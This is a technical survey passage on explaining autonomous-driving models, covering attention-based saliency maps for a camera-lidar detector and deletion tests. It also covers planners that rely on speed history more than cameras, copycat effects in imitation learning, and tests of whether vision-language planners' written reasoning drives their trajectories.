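Using an action value as the target causes a further problem, because it measures how good the situation is as well as how good the action is. Suppose the four speeds have values of 12, 14, 11 and 6, and the agent picks 10 km/h because its value is 14. A truck that lowers all four values by 3 can appear bright in the map, yet the agent would pick 10 km/h with or without it. The gradient of the difference between two speeds' values, such as $Q(10) - Q(30)$, would cancel this shared effect and show what favoured the slower speed.

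Cai and colleagues also conjecture that the agent infers other drivers' intentions from the sequence of frames. A simple way to check whether it uses the motion of their vehicles would be to replace the two older frames with copies of the newest. The simulator could also solve the baseline problem. An engineer could remove one vehicle from the scene and simulate the lidar again, so that the beams hit whatever stood behind it. Comparing the agent's new choice of speed with the original would show whether that vehicle had affected the decision.

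## A camera and lidar detector explained from its attention weights

Explaining a lidar detector by removing points takes hundreds or thousands of runs, and a detector that also uses cameras needs masks for the images too. A transformer's attention weights are a quicker source of evidence because the model computes them anyway. Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, used these weights to explain a detector that finds objects using six cameras and lidar. They checked the resulting saliency maps by masking the input and ran a lidar-only version in a research car.

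### One list of tokens for seven sensors

The detector is a modified version of the Cross Modal Transformer (CMT), which Yan, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Cross Modal Transformer* (2023). One network turns each camera image into a grid of 40 × 100 patches, and another turns the lidar points into a bird's-eye view of 180 × 180 cells. Every patch and every cell becomes a token:

$$6 \times 40 \times 100 + 180 \times 180 = 24{,}000 + 32{,}400 = 56{,}400$$

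With CMT's standard settings, a patch covers 16 × 16 pixels and a cell is 60 centimetres wide. CMT adds an encoding of 3D position to each token and puts all the tokens in one list. Because it doesn't merge camera and lidar features in a shared grid, each token comes from one sensor, and an engineer can split the attention weights by sensor.

The detector then uses a set of vectors called object queries to gather information from the list. Each query starts from a position in space and ends up describing one possible object. In each of six layers, cross-attention updates the query using attention weights over all 56,400 tokens. Each layer has eight attention heads, which do this in parallel with different learned projections. After the last layer, small networks turn each query into a box with a class and a confidence score.

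### From 48 weights to one score

Six layers with eight heads give 48 weights for every pair of query and token. If the detector had 900 queries, that would come to 2.4 billion weights, or 4.9 gigabytes at two bytes each. Most queries find nothing, so Beemelmanns and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring ones and drop any below a confidence threshold. With 20 queries left, the weights take up about 108 megabytes. The method then averages over the layers and heads:

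$$\bar{A}_{q,s} = \frac{1}{6 \times 8}\sum_{\ell=1}^{6}\sum_{h=1}^{8} A^{(\ell)}_{h,q,s}$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}_{h,q,s}$ is the attention weight from query $q$ to token $s$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. To map the whole scene, the method scores each token by the highest averaged weight it receives from any of the remaining queries. It maps the 32,400 lidar scores back to their cells and each camera's 4,000 scores back to their patches, then enlarges each camera's map to the size of the image. To explain only the detection of the pedestrian in the dusk scene, an engineer would use the weights from that pedestrian's query alone.

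Getting the attention weights takes a little extra computation because CMT's published code uses FlashAttention, which doesn't keep them. An engineer has to turn FlashAttention off or recompute the weights for the selected queries.

The averaging over layers goes back to an earlier study of a detector with six cameras and no lidar. In *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023), Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein found that each layer concentrated on a different part of a pedestrian, with a preference for the lower torso and legs, so a map from a single layer often left out parts that other layers had used. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, the maps became meaningless, as expected if the maps depend on what the network has learned. When they randomized only the transformer's weights and kept the trained image network, the maps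 were noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects. Part of what looks sensible in such a map can therefore come from the image network alone.

The method only produces maps for queries above the confidence threshold, so if the detector misses the pedestrian, she gets no map. A missed pedestrian is the case that an engineer would most want to understand. The maps also leave out information passed between queries. In every layer, the queries attend to one another before they attend to the sensor data, so the pedestrian's query can pick up information from the van's query that doesn't appear in the cross-attention weights.

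### What a sensor's share means

The averaged weights also give a number for each sensor. Beemelmanns and colleagues add up the attention on one sensor's tokens and divide it by the total:

$$C_m = \frac{\sum_{q}\sum_{s \in F_m} \bar{A}_{q,s}}{\sum_{q}\sum_{s} \bar{A}_{q,s}}$$

$F_m$ is the set of tokens from sensor $m$, which is either the lidar or one of the cameras. The weights of each query sum to one, so the denominator is the number of queries. A sensor's share for a scene is therefore the average of its shares for the detections in that scene. If 60 per cent of the pedestrian query's attention weight is on the lidar and 80 per cent of the van query's is, the lidar's share for the two together is 70 per cent.

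Such percentages are hard to interpret without a reference point, such as an even spread of attention over all tokens. The lidar supplies 32,400 of the 56,400 tokens, so an even spread would give it 57 per cent and each camera 7 per cent. The pedestrian's 60 per cent for the lidar is therefore close to even. If her query gave 22 per cent to the front camera, that would be three times the camera's even share, and arguably more interesting. The reference point also depends on the design of the network, since a finer lidar grid would raise the lidar's even share.

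A sensor's share of attention doesn't measure its causal effect on the detection, because that effect also depends on the size of the vector that each weight multiplies. If the camera tokens have 40 per cent of the weight but their vectors are a tenth as long as the lidar's, they supply only about 6 per cent of the sum when all the vectors point the same way. Attention and effect can also differ when the sensors provide overlapping evidence. If the cameras alone are enough to find the pedestrian, switching off the lidar changes nothing.

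Earlier layers also influence later ones. By the sixth layer, the query already contains camera information from the first five, and this information helps determine which lidar cells it attends to. The formula attributes that attention to lidar alone.

Each token contains information from a wider area than its own patch or cell, because the networks that produce the tokens combine neighbouring pixels and points. The lidar tokens also combine information from different times, because Yan and colleagues merge the points from nine earlier sweeps into the current one. At 20 sweeps a second, this covers almost half a second. A pedestrian at walking pace moves about 63 centimetres in that time, slightly more than the width of a cell. A bright cell therefore can't show whether the detector relied on where the pedestrian is now or where she was half a second ago.

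### Masking the highest and lowest scores

Beemelmanns and colleagues checked the maps with a deletion test on the images and the lidar data, then repeated it, removing the lowest-scoring parts first. They deleted all lidar points in the selected cells and replaced the selected pixels in each image with that image's mean colour.

They measured the effect on the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it estimates their position, size, heading and speed. With the full input, the detector scores 0.729. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, multiplied by 100, so if masking had no effect, the value would be 72.9.

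| Saliency map | Highest scores masked first (lower is better) | Lowest scores masked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2 | 52.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Attention, maximum over layers | 12.9 | 65.5 |
| Attention, average over layers and heads | 12.2 | 65.7 |
| Attention, last layer only | 11.2 | 64.6 |

All the attention maps did far better than random masking and clearly better than Grad-CAM. In the second test, the averaged attention kept 90 per cent of the largest possible area, so the detector hardly needed most of the inputs that the map scored low. The researchers masked the raw pixels and points, so the result also shows that assigning a token's score to its own patch or cell works reasonably well on average, even though the token also contains information from its surroundings.

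The choice between the attention maps is less clear. Beemelmanns and colleagues prefer the average over layers as the best compromise between the two tests, but the last layer alone did better when they masked the highest scores first. Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues (2025) call aggregation across layers crucial in *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development*, which describes results from the EU project that funded the work. These numbers don't support such a strong claim. In the 2023 study, the maximum over layers and Grad-CAM did better than the average, and the last layer did worse. An engineer with a new detector should therefore test several ways of combining the layers instead of adopting one from a paper.

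Random masking is also an easy baseline to beat. The test measures how well the detector finds objects, so any map that highlights objects should do well. CMT's attention concentrates near the positions where the queries start and end, which are usually on or near objects. A map that highlighted only the detector's own boxes would be a harder baseline, but the paper doesn't include one. It also doesn't compare the lidar attention with the number of points in each cell, although many cells are empty and masking an empty cell has no effect.

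The missing comparison with D-RISE is a larger gap. Beemelmanns and colleagues considered this random-masking method but dropped it because it would take too long to run with several cameras and lidar. At 5,000 masks per frame and 50 milliseconds per run, computing maps for all 6,019 validation frames would take more than 17 days, not counting the time to test them. But 200 frames would have been enough for a rough comparison and would take about 14 hours, unless masking seven sensors requires many more runs. Other partners in the project extended D-RISE to PETR, a detector that uses several cameras but no lidar. Aranjuelo and colleagues report that the method was slow and that the background influenced its maps, whether or not it was relevant.

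Both tests average over the whole validation set. The maps could be wrong for one pedestrian in twenty and the area would barely change, so a good result doesn't show that the map for a particular detection is right. To check the map for the pedestrian at dusk, an engineer would have to mask the highlighted parts of that scene and see whether her box disappears, which takes only a few runs.

The tests also don't check the sensor shares. At each step, the researchers masked the same fraction of every image and of the lidar grid, which tests the ranking of patches within an image and of cells within the grid, but not whether the shares of 60 per cent for the lidar and 22 per cent for the front camera are accurate. To test the shares, the researchers could remove one sensor at a time and compare the drop in performance with that sensor's share.

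### The dispute over attention

Researchers who study language models debated whether attention explains a model's predictions before driving researchers took up the question. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that the attention weights of text classifiers often agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that constructing different weights for a single prediction doesn't show that a trained network would ever arrive at them. In their view, whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation.

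Beemelmanns and colleagues take from this dispute that raw attention may not reflect causal influence and therefore needs testing. They found that this detector's attention agrees, on average, with the effect of removing parts of the input, which answers one of the objections. Their results don't address whether different attention weights could produce the same boxes. That may not matter much to an engineer who only wants to know which regions to examine. It matters more if someone presents the sensor shares as a measurement, because another set of weights with the same output could give different shares.

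### Training with whole sensors missing

A test that removes one sensor at a time has a problem of its own. If a detector has never run without lidar, removing the lidar may cause it to fail altogether, which says little about how much a particular detection depended on the lidar. CMT behaves this way after ordinary training. Yan and colleagues therefore also trained it on lidar alone in a quarter of cases, on cameras alone in another quarter, and on both in the remaining half. They call this masked-modal training. The table gives the mean average precision, a measure of how reliably the detector finds objects:

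| Training | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.691 | 0.487 | 0.000 |
| With whole sensors masked | 0.703 | 0.617 | 0.383 |

After ordinary training, the detector found nothing useful without lidar, even with its camera images intact. In the dusk scene, it would miss both the pedestrian and the parked van, and a test that removes sensors would attribute both detections to the lidar. After the other kind of training, the detector may still find the van from the cameras alone. If it then misses only the pedestrian, that suggests it relied on lidar to detect her.

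This argument is an inference from the accuracy figures, since neither Yan and colleagues nor Beemelmanns and colleagues tested whether the training makes explanations more faithful. The argument applies only to tests that remove a whole sensor, because the training never included images with grey patches or lidar sweeps with a few cells missing. The extra training also produces a different network, whose results explain a car's detections only if the car uses that network. Within those limits, the training should also help with Shapley values, which require running the network on many combinations of sensors.

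The retrained detector still depends much more on lidar than on cameras. Removing all six cameras lowers its nuScenes Detection Score by 4.8 points out of 72.9, and removing the lidar lowers it by 28.2. (The paper's text swaps these two drops, but its table is correct.) Removing a single camera lowers the score by 0.7 points on average, and removing the front camera lowers it by 1.1. These are measured effects, but they are averages over a whole dataset, so they can't replace an attention share for a single detection. If the attention shares averaged about 57 per cent for the lidar and 43 per cent for the cameras over the same dataset, they would considerably understate the difference.

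Yan and colleagues introduced this training for safety, since a sensor can fail on the road. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested it on six detectors with MultiCorrupt, a version of nuScenes with ten kinds of simulated fault, such as fog, missing cameras and misaligned sensors. They report how much higher or lower each detector scores than a standard one, BEVFusion, averaged over the faults:

| Detector | Ordinary training | With whole sensors masked |
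|---|---|---|
| CMT | +0.9% | +7.2% |
| SparseFusion | +3.0% | +5.0% |
| IS-Fusion | +0.8% | +2.7% |
| DeepInteraction | −7.2% | −1.2% |
| TransFusion | −1.7% | −2.0% |
| BEVFusion | 0 | −5.5% |

Four detectors became more robust and two became less so. BEVFusion also lost accuracy on undamaged data, from 0.714 to 0.687. Part of the reason may be that BEVFusion joins camera and lidar features in one grid, so a missing sensor changes every cell, whereas in CMT the other sensors' tokens stay the same. Aranjuelo and colleagues likewise conclude that handling the sensors independently helps robustness and that combining their features early harms it.

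Beemelmanns and colleagues describe their detector as the most robust of those compared, which is true of these six. But another detector, MEFormer, scored slightly higher, at 7.4 per cent, in the earlier table by Aranjuelo and colleagues. *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024) introduced MEFormer to reduce reliance on lidar, after finding that CMT still performs much worse without it.

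### The version in the car

The research car karl. runs a simpler detector than the one in the tests. Beemelmanns and colleagues switched off the camera branch because they had little training data and wanted to avoid synchronising and calibrating the sensors. Two lidars at the front supply the points, and the grid has 128 × 128 cells, so the transformer processes 16,384 tokens instead of 56,400. On an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, one run takes 24.4 milliseconds on average, and 99 per cent of runs finish within 28.8 milliseconds.

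A dashboard screen shows the detected boxes, their uncertainty and the attention map over the lidar points. At 8 metres per second the car travels 20 centimetres during an average run, so the display can keep up with the scene.

The prototype shows that a car can display attention maps while it drives, but it ran with the cameras off. Six cameras would add 24,000 tokens and the network that computes them, and the prototype doesn't show that the system could run at the same speed with that extra work. The paper doesn't separately report how long it takes to extract and draw the maps. According to the project page, the interface also displays each sensor's share of the attention, but with the cameras off the lidar's share is always 100 per cent.

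### Attention inside a planner

Like the maps from OccAM's Laser, these maps explain a detection, not the braking that follows. TransFuser, a planner for the CARLA simulator, uses attention between camera and lidar to reach a driving decision. Prakash, Chitta and Geiger (2021), in *Multi-Modal Fusion Transformer for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built it from two networks, one for the front camera and one for a bird's-eye view of the lidar points. At four stages, a transformer applies attention across the tokens of both networks. The planner then reduces the results to a single vector, from which it computes the positions the car should drive to.

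The researchers examined 1,000 frames at junctions, with 64 tokens from the image and 64 from the lidar. For tokens in the area of the junction, they looked up the five others with the highest attention weights:

| Token | All five in the other sensor | At least one in the other sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 62.8% | 88.9% |
| Lidar | 78.5% | 99.0% |
| Five chosen at random | 2.9% | 97.1% |

They conclude that TransFuser combines the two sensors effectively. The last row, which is not in the paper, shows that only the first column supports this. Half of all tokens belong to the other sensor, so five random picks would almost always include at least one of them. The rate for image tokens is lower than this chance level.

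The longer paper, *TransFuser* (2022), reports only the weaker measure, for a version with 110 image tokens and 64 lidar tokens. In the first of the four transformers, nearly all image tokens had a lidar token among their top five, while almost no lidar tokens had an image token among theirs. Random picks would include an image token 99 per cent of the time, so attention at that stage strongly favours lidar. In the last transformer, the figures were 78 to 90 per cent for image tokens and 90 to 100 per cent for lidar tokens, depending on the head. Random picks would give 90 and 99 per cent, yet the paper describes these results as extensive attention between the sensors.

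*TransFuser* also includes an experiment closer to a causal test, using versions of the planner trained with information flowing in only one direction between the two networks. The driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations, was 46.4 with flow from lidar to camera only and 48.0 with flow from camera to lidar only. Three training runs of the full planner averaged between 49.5 and 56.7. Blocking one direction therefore did little harm compared with the variation between runs, regardless of how much attention weight that direction normally received. But each version was trained from the start without the blocked connection, so it could have learned to do without it. Blocking the connection in a finished planner would show more directly whether its decisions depend on it.

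The attention maps for individual frames highlight areas near vehicles and traffic lights, which looks sensible, but they only show which tokens attended to which others. Each lidar token covers an area about 4 metres wide, enough to include the pedestrian and much of the van. The standard planner also has no query that represents the driving decision the way an object query represents a detection. An engineer can see that a camera token attended to lidar data near the pedestrian, but not whether that information affected the planned path.

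One variant in the same paper could make this easier to trace. It replaces the final averaging of features with a dedicated token that collects information for the planner, and it drove about as well as the standard version, scoring 54.2. That token's attention weights would show which features it drew on just before planning. An engineer could average the weights over heads and split them by sensor, as in the detector, then mask the highlighted regions and measure how far the planned path moves. The split would separate the two sensors' contributions less clearly than in CMT, because TransFuser's camera and lidar tokens have already exchanged information several times by then.

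## Speed and motion history: when a planner hardly uses its cameras

Comparing attention on cameras with attention on lidar leaves out the motion data, which are by far the smallest input stream but can still dominate the plan. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) blanked all six input images to a trained camera-based planner and found that its planned paths hardly got worse. Their paper is a criticism of how researchers test planners, but its main experiment also works as an attribution test that masks a whole input stream.

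### Blank images and false speeds

Li and colleagues tested VAD, a planner that represents lane lines and other road users as vectors and also receives the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate. They ran the trained network on nuScenes with altered inputs and measured how far the planned path was from the human driver's, how often it hit another road user and how often it crossed a kerb.

| Change to the input | Distance from the human's path | Collisions | Kerb crossings | Object detection score |
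|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Simulated rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 |
| All images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |

The network detected nothing when given blank images, yet the average distance between its planned path and the human's rose by only 9 centimetres. False speed readings increased the distance far more. Halving the speed caused about half the error of setting it to zero, so the length of the planned path seems to grow almost in proportion to the speed reading. When the speed was set to 100 metres per second, the planned path was on average 208 metres from the human's.

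An attribution needs the distance $D$ between the original plan and the altered one, whereas the table compares each plan with the human's path. If $E$ is the original error and $E'$ the error after the change, the triangle inequality still gives limits:

$$|E' - E| \le D \le E' + E$$

Blanking the images therefore moved the plan by between 0.09 and 0.83 metres on average, while setting the speed to zero moved it by between 5.79 and 6.53 metres. Even the lower limit for speed is about seven times the upper limit for the images.

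The two changes are not equivalent, though, because blanking the images removes information, while setting the speed to zero gives the planner false information. A planner should respond strongly to its speed, since a stationary car should plan a much shorter path than a moving one. The planner's weak response to the images is the worrying result.

Even that result is an average, so the cameras could have mattered a great deal in a few frames. If blanking the images made the path 4.5 metres worse in 2 per cent of frames and changed nothing in the rest, the average would rise by the 9 centimetres in the table. Li and colleagues classify 73.9 per cent of nuScenes as driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. Blanking the images did raise kerb crossings by half, on a measure they introduced. That measure is also flawed, because a car that plans to stand still almost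 never crosses a kerb.

When Li and colleagues trained their own simple planner to recognise the road map as well, its collision rate fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent on turns but rose from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent on straight roads. Because turns make up only about 13 per cent of the evaluation scenes, the overall average got worse. An engineer who wants to know whether a planner uses its cameras should therefore report attributions separately for turns, stops and straight driving.

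The same paper shows that speed can reach the plan by two routes, since some planners add it to both the bird's-eye view and the final planning step. VAD's average error was 0.37 metres with speed in both places, 0.72 metres with speed only in the bird's-eye view, and 1.25 metres with speed in neither. An engineer who masks the speed vector only in the planning step would leave the other copy in place and underestimate speed's influence on the plan.

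### A planner with 21 inputs

A few months earlier, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, had built a planner with no cameras or lidar at all. Its input is 21 numbers: twelve for the car's position and heading in four past frames, three for its velocity and turning rate, three for the matching accelerations, and three that encode a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Three ordinary network layers turn these into a trajectory. The researchers added the inputs one group at a time:

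| Inputs | Distance from the human's path | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Past path | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| Past path and acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| Past path, acceleration and velocity | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| All of these and the command | 0.29 m | 0.19% |

VAD, with six cameras, had an error of 0.37 metres and a collision rate of 0.14 per cent in the same comparison. Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference in collision rates amounts to two or three cases among 4,819. The collision measure is also coarse, with grid cells half a metre wide, and the human driver's own path counts as a collision in 2 per cent of the validation samples.

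Some of the planner's success comes from inputs that contain information about the path it is supposed to predict. The command, for example, is "turn left" if the human driver moves more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds. The past path also comes from a human driver, not the planner. Li and colleagues dropped the past path from their own version because it might leak the answer, but kept the command, and still got an error of 0.35 metres. That version crossed kerbs in 2.93 per cent of cases, compared with 1.59 per cent for UniAD with speed in both places, so the cameras do help a planner stay on the road.

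Zhai's table is a kind of attribution, since it shows how much error each group of inputs removes. Velocity removes only 0.14 metres because it was added after four past positions, which already show roughly how fast the car is going. If velocity had been added first, the reduction would probably have been much larger. Retraining with and without an input measures what it adds to the other inputs, while altering it in a trained network measures how much that network uses it, so velocity can score low on the first test and very high on the second.

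### Why copying pays

On recorded drives, the driver nearly always continues the previous action. A minute of driving, recorded at ten readings a second, might include one three-second stretch of braking. A model that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong at only two of the 600 readings, when the braking starts and when it ends. A model that predicts braking from the pedestrians it detects, and is right 98 per cent of the time, is wrong at twelve. Training therefore favours the model that copies, even though it would never start to brake on the road.

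*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses a brake light to illustrate the problem. Two networks with the same design learn to drive from recordings. One sees the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. The first network can predict braking very well from whether the light is already on. But braking is what turns on the light, so the network learns to brake only when the car is already braking. The second network has to use what it sees through the windscreen, such as a pedestrian, and drives better despite having less information.

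The speed log works like the brake light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this special case, where the misleading signal is the previous action, the copycat problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also uses the term "latching problem" and treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

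De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V. A network that received its past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when the two networks drove, the one with history covered little more than half the distance and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision figures varied widely between runs, but two other driving studies that de Haan and colleagues cite also found that history made driving worse.

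### A heat map that looks right

A camera saliency map can look sensible even when the planner mostly copies the car's recent motion. In the dusk scene, half a second after braking began, the speed log already shows the car slowing at 3 metres per second squared. A hypothetical planner that has cameras and motion data but no lidar, and mostly copies this log, brakes at 3.0 metres per second squared. It brakes at 2.8 with the pedestrian hidden in every image, and at 2.75 with all the images blank.

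The braking drops to 0.4 if an engineer replaces the log with a constant 8 metres per second and leaves the images alone. The cameras account for 0.25 of the braking, and the pedestrian for 0.2 of that 0.25. But an image attribution map scaled to add up to one would give her 80 per cent, and anyone looking at it would conclude that the car is braking for her. A deletion test on the images would support the map, because removing her first causes the steepest fall in braking.

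The map ranks the image regions correctly but doesn't show how little the images matter. Any method that masks only images, like the one Yang and colleagues used on UniAD, can produce such a map. Measuring the planner's braking with every image blank, and separately with an altered speed log, would reveal the problem.

Removing the speed log from the network's inputs may not stop it from copying the car's past motion. A network that sees several video frames can estimate the car's speed from how fast the road markings and kerbs move through the image. Its saliency map would then highlight the road edges, which looks like careful lane keeping.

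Attribution also can't show which inputs the planner should use. It can show that a network relies on the brake light, but someone has to know that human drivers don't brake because of the light. De Haan and colleagues use experiments to look for the right inputs. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off and give it the list of missing inputs, so it learns to drive with any subset. They then let the network drive with different subsets, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions, and keep the subset that works best. Like training with whole sensors missing, training with random inputs missing should also make masking tests fairer.

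### Scoring a time series

An engineer masking motion data can mask a whole channel (such as speed), a single reading, or a window of time. Masking a single reading is rarely useful, for the same reason as masking a single video frame. Setting one speed reading to zero when the car is moving at 8 metres per second would have an effect, but the effect would come from the unrealistic deceleration, since a drop to zero within a hundredth of a second implies 800 metres per second squared.

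Masking one channel doesn't remove all of its information, because related channels still carry some of it. If the engineer replaces the speed with a constant, the acceleration and past path still show that the car is slowing. The network can recover the missing information from them or react to the contradiction. A better test is to choose a new speed curve and compute the matching acceleration and positions from it. The channels then agree, so the score measures the effect of the whole motion history instead of one sensor reading. The video will still show the original motion unless a simulator can change that too.

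Windows suit questions about timing, such as whether the planner used the slowing of the past half-second or something earlier. A window that runs up to the present has only one edge where a jump can occur, so holding the speed at its value from half a second ago gives a smooth curve. Because the car was slowing, this also raises the current speed slightly. The engineer has to keep that in mind, since planners respond strongly to current speed.

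Neighbouring readings carry nearly the same information, and the way they share the credit depends on the baseline value. Suppose a network's only use of the log is to estimate the car's acceleration by subtracting the speed one second ago, $v_0 = 9$, from the speed now, $v_1 = 8$:

$$y = v_1 - v_0 = -1$$

Integrated gradients multiply each reading's distance from its baseline by the slope, which is $+1$ for $v_1$ and $-1$ for $v_0$. Three reasonable baselines give three different answers:

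| Baseline | Score of the speed now | Score of the speed one second ago | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +8 | −9 | −1 |
| Constant 8 m/s | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Constant 9 m/s | −1 | 0 | −1 |

All three sums are correct, but the way each is split between the readings is arbitrary. With the zero baseline, two large scores nearly cancel, so a plot of their absolute values would make the log look enormously important. Adding up the signed scores over the window avoids this problem, but it doesn't show which moment mattered.

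A baseline that holds speed constant at its current value is better than zero for testing whether the car's slowing mattered, because the score then leaves out the effect of the current speed itself.

Sampling a history from another recording avoids inventing a speed curve, but the engineer still has to choose how to sample. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, describe a disagreement between researchers who draw replacements that fit the remaining inputs and those who ignore those inputs, on the grounds that removing an input is an intervention and should break its links to the rest. For the car at dusk, a log that fits the video would also show a car slowing down, so swapping it in would change almost nothing. A log drawn at random might show a car on a fast road at 14 metres per second, and the planner would respond to the contradiction with the video.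 A compromise would be to sample several logs that end at the current speed and average the results.

### An agent's own past against its neighbours

Makansi and colleagues asked the same question about networks that predict where other people and vehicles will go. Such a network would forecast the pedestrian's path from her past movement and that of everyone nearby. They used Shapley values, which average each input's effect over combinations of the other inputs. They explained the size of the prediction error instead of the prediction, so an input scores well if it makes the forecast more accurate.

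For the baseline, they replaced the agent's own past with a stationary track and removed neighbours by cutting their connections in the network. Because the set of neighbours differs from scene to scene, they averaged the highest neighbour score from each scene over the dataset.

On two pedestrian datasets and on nuScenes, almost all the credit went to the agent's own past. The highest-scoring neighbour in each scene scored close to zero, about the same as an unrelated agent that the researchers inserted at random. Picking the highest score should have pushed the result upwards by chance, which makes a value near zero more convincing.

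On recordings of professional basketball, by contrast, removing all the other players and the ball raised the strongest model's average error from 4.78 to 7.49 and more than doubled its error at the end of the predicted path. On nuScenes, removing the neighbours left the same model's average error at 0.26. The networks can therefore learn to use neighbours, but doing so offered little benefit on the driving and pedestrian recordings.

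The large score for an agent's own past partly reflects the baseline. If a walking person's past is replaced with standing still, the network receives false input, just as it does with a speed of zero, so it naturally forecasts badly. The finding about neighbours doesn't depend on that choice of baseline. On the basketball data, Makansi and colleagues also replaced neighbours with players from other games instead of removing them, and reached the same conclusions. They warn that a low score doesn't mean neighbours have no influence in reality, because the network may have failed to learn that influence.

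*Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* (2022) adapts another attribution method, integrated gradients, to predicted paths. Its results would also depend on the baseline.

### Planners that write out their reasoning

Some newer planners build on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Many of them generate a sentence or more of reasoning before the trajectory, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is entering the road. If the trajectory depended on that text, the text would be an explanation anyone could read.

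In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this by training versions of the same planner with different inputs. They built about 50,000 training samples from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded driving with a simulator, and used GPT-4.1 to write reasoning that matched what the human driver did next. The planner receives the car's current motion, past path and route as text. The table gives nuPlan's planning scores at three seconds, where higher is better. In the closed-loop test, the planner's output moves the simulated car.

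| Images | Written reasoning | Motion data and route | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Yes | No | All | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No | No | All | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No past path | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Route only | 57.7 | 81.3 |
| Yes | Yes | None | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The version without images or reasoning did as well as the full one. Most of the drop in open-loop score came from removing the current motion, which lowered the score by 25 points after the past path had already been removed. The route accounted for only about three points. A second vision-language model showed the same pattern, as did OmniDrive, an existing planner whose developers had tried to reduce its dependence on motion data.

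Each version in the table could adapt to what it was missing, so Song and colleagues also tested the finished full version with false inputs. Replacing its images with those of a contradictory scene lowered the open-loop score from 92.6 to 92.4. Replacing the decision in its written reasoning with an incompatible one had the same small effect. The scores don't measure how far the plans moved, but a planner that followed either false input would be unlikely to score nearly as well.

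They then fed a false sideways speed, equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed, to a version of the planner with additional reinforcement learning. The end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false speed would have carried the car. Song and colleagues argue that a planner that used its images would correct the error. Some reliance on the speed reading is reasonable, since the car's instruments measure speed more directly than its cameras do, but that can't justify a response twice the size of the error. When the researchers mirrored the past path, so that a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right, the plan reversed direction too. In every case they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the original direction.

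Attention weights would have been a misleading guide to how much this planner relies on its written reasoning. In the last layer, the trajectory tokens gave 27 per cent of their attention to the motion data and route, 19 per cent to the written reasoning and under 2 per cent to the images. Yet replacing the decision in the reasoning made almost no difference to the score of a closely related version of the planner.

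### Editing the reasoning of released models

Song and colleagues trained most of the planners they tested, so their results could reflect how those planners were trained. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four released models without retraining them. They edited the text that each model had written, let the model continue from the edited text to a trajectory, and measured how far the trajectory moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording of the same text. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

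| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.01 m | 0.20 m | 0.02 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | 0.02 m | −0.02 m | 0.11 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.11 m | 0.26 m | 0.04 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 3.24 m |
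| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m | 0.60 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA reacted more to missing text than to text with a different meaning. Replacing the text with dots had nearly as much effect as deleting it, so the model apparently needs normal text there but makes little use of its meaning. ORION's planner doesn't read the text directly, which may explain its weak response. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to meaning, but the largest effect was only 19 per cent of the effect of blanking its cameras.

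These models clearly use their cameras. Blanking them moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres, while VAD's plans moved by at most 0.83 metres. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the datasets and planning horizons differ and a longer path has more room to diverge. Manalu and colleagues left the motion data unchanged, so their results don't show whether the cameras or the speed history had more influence.

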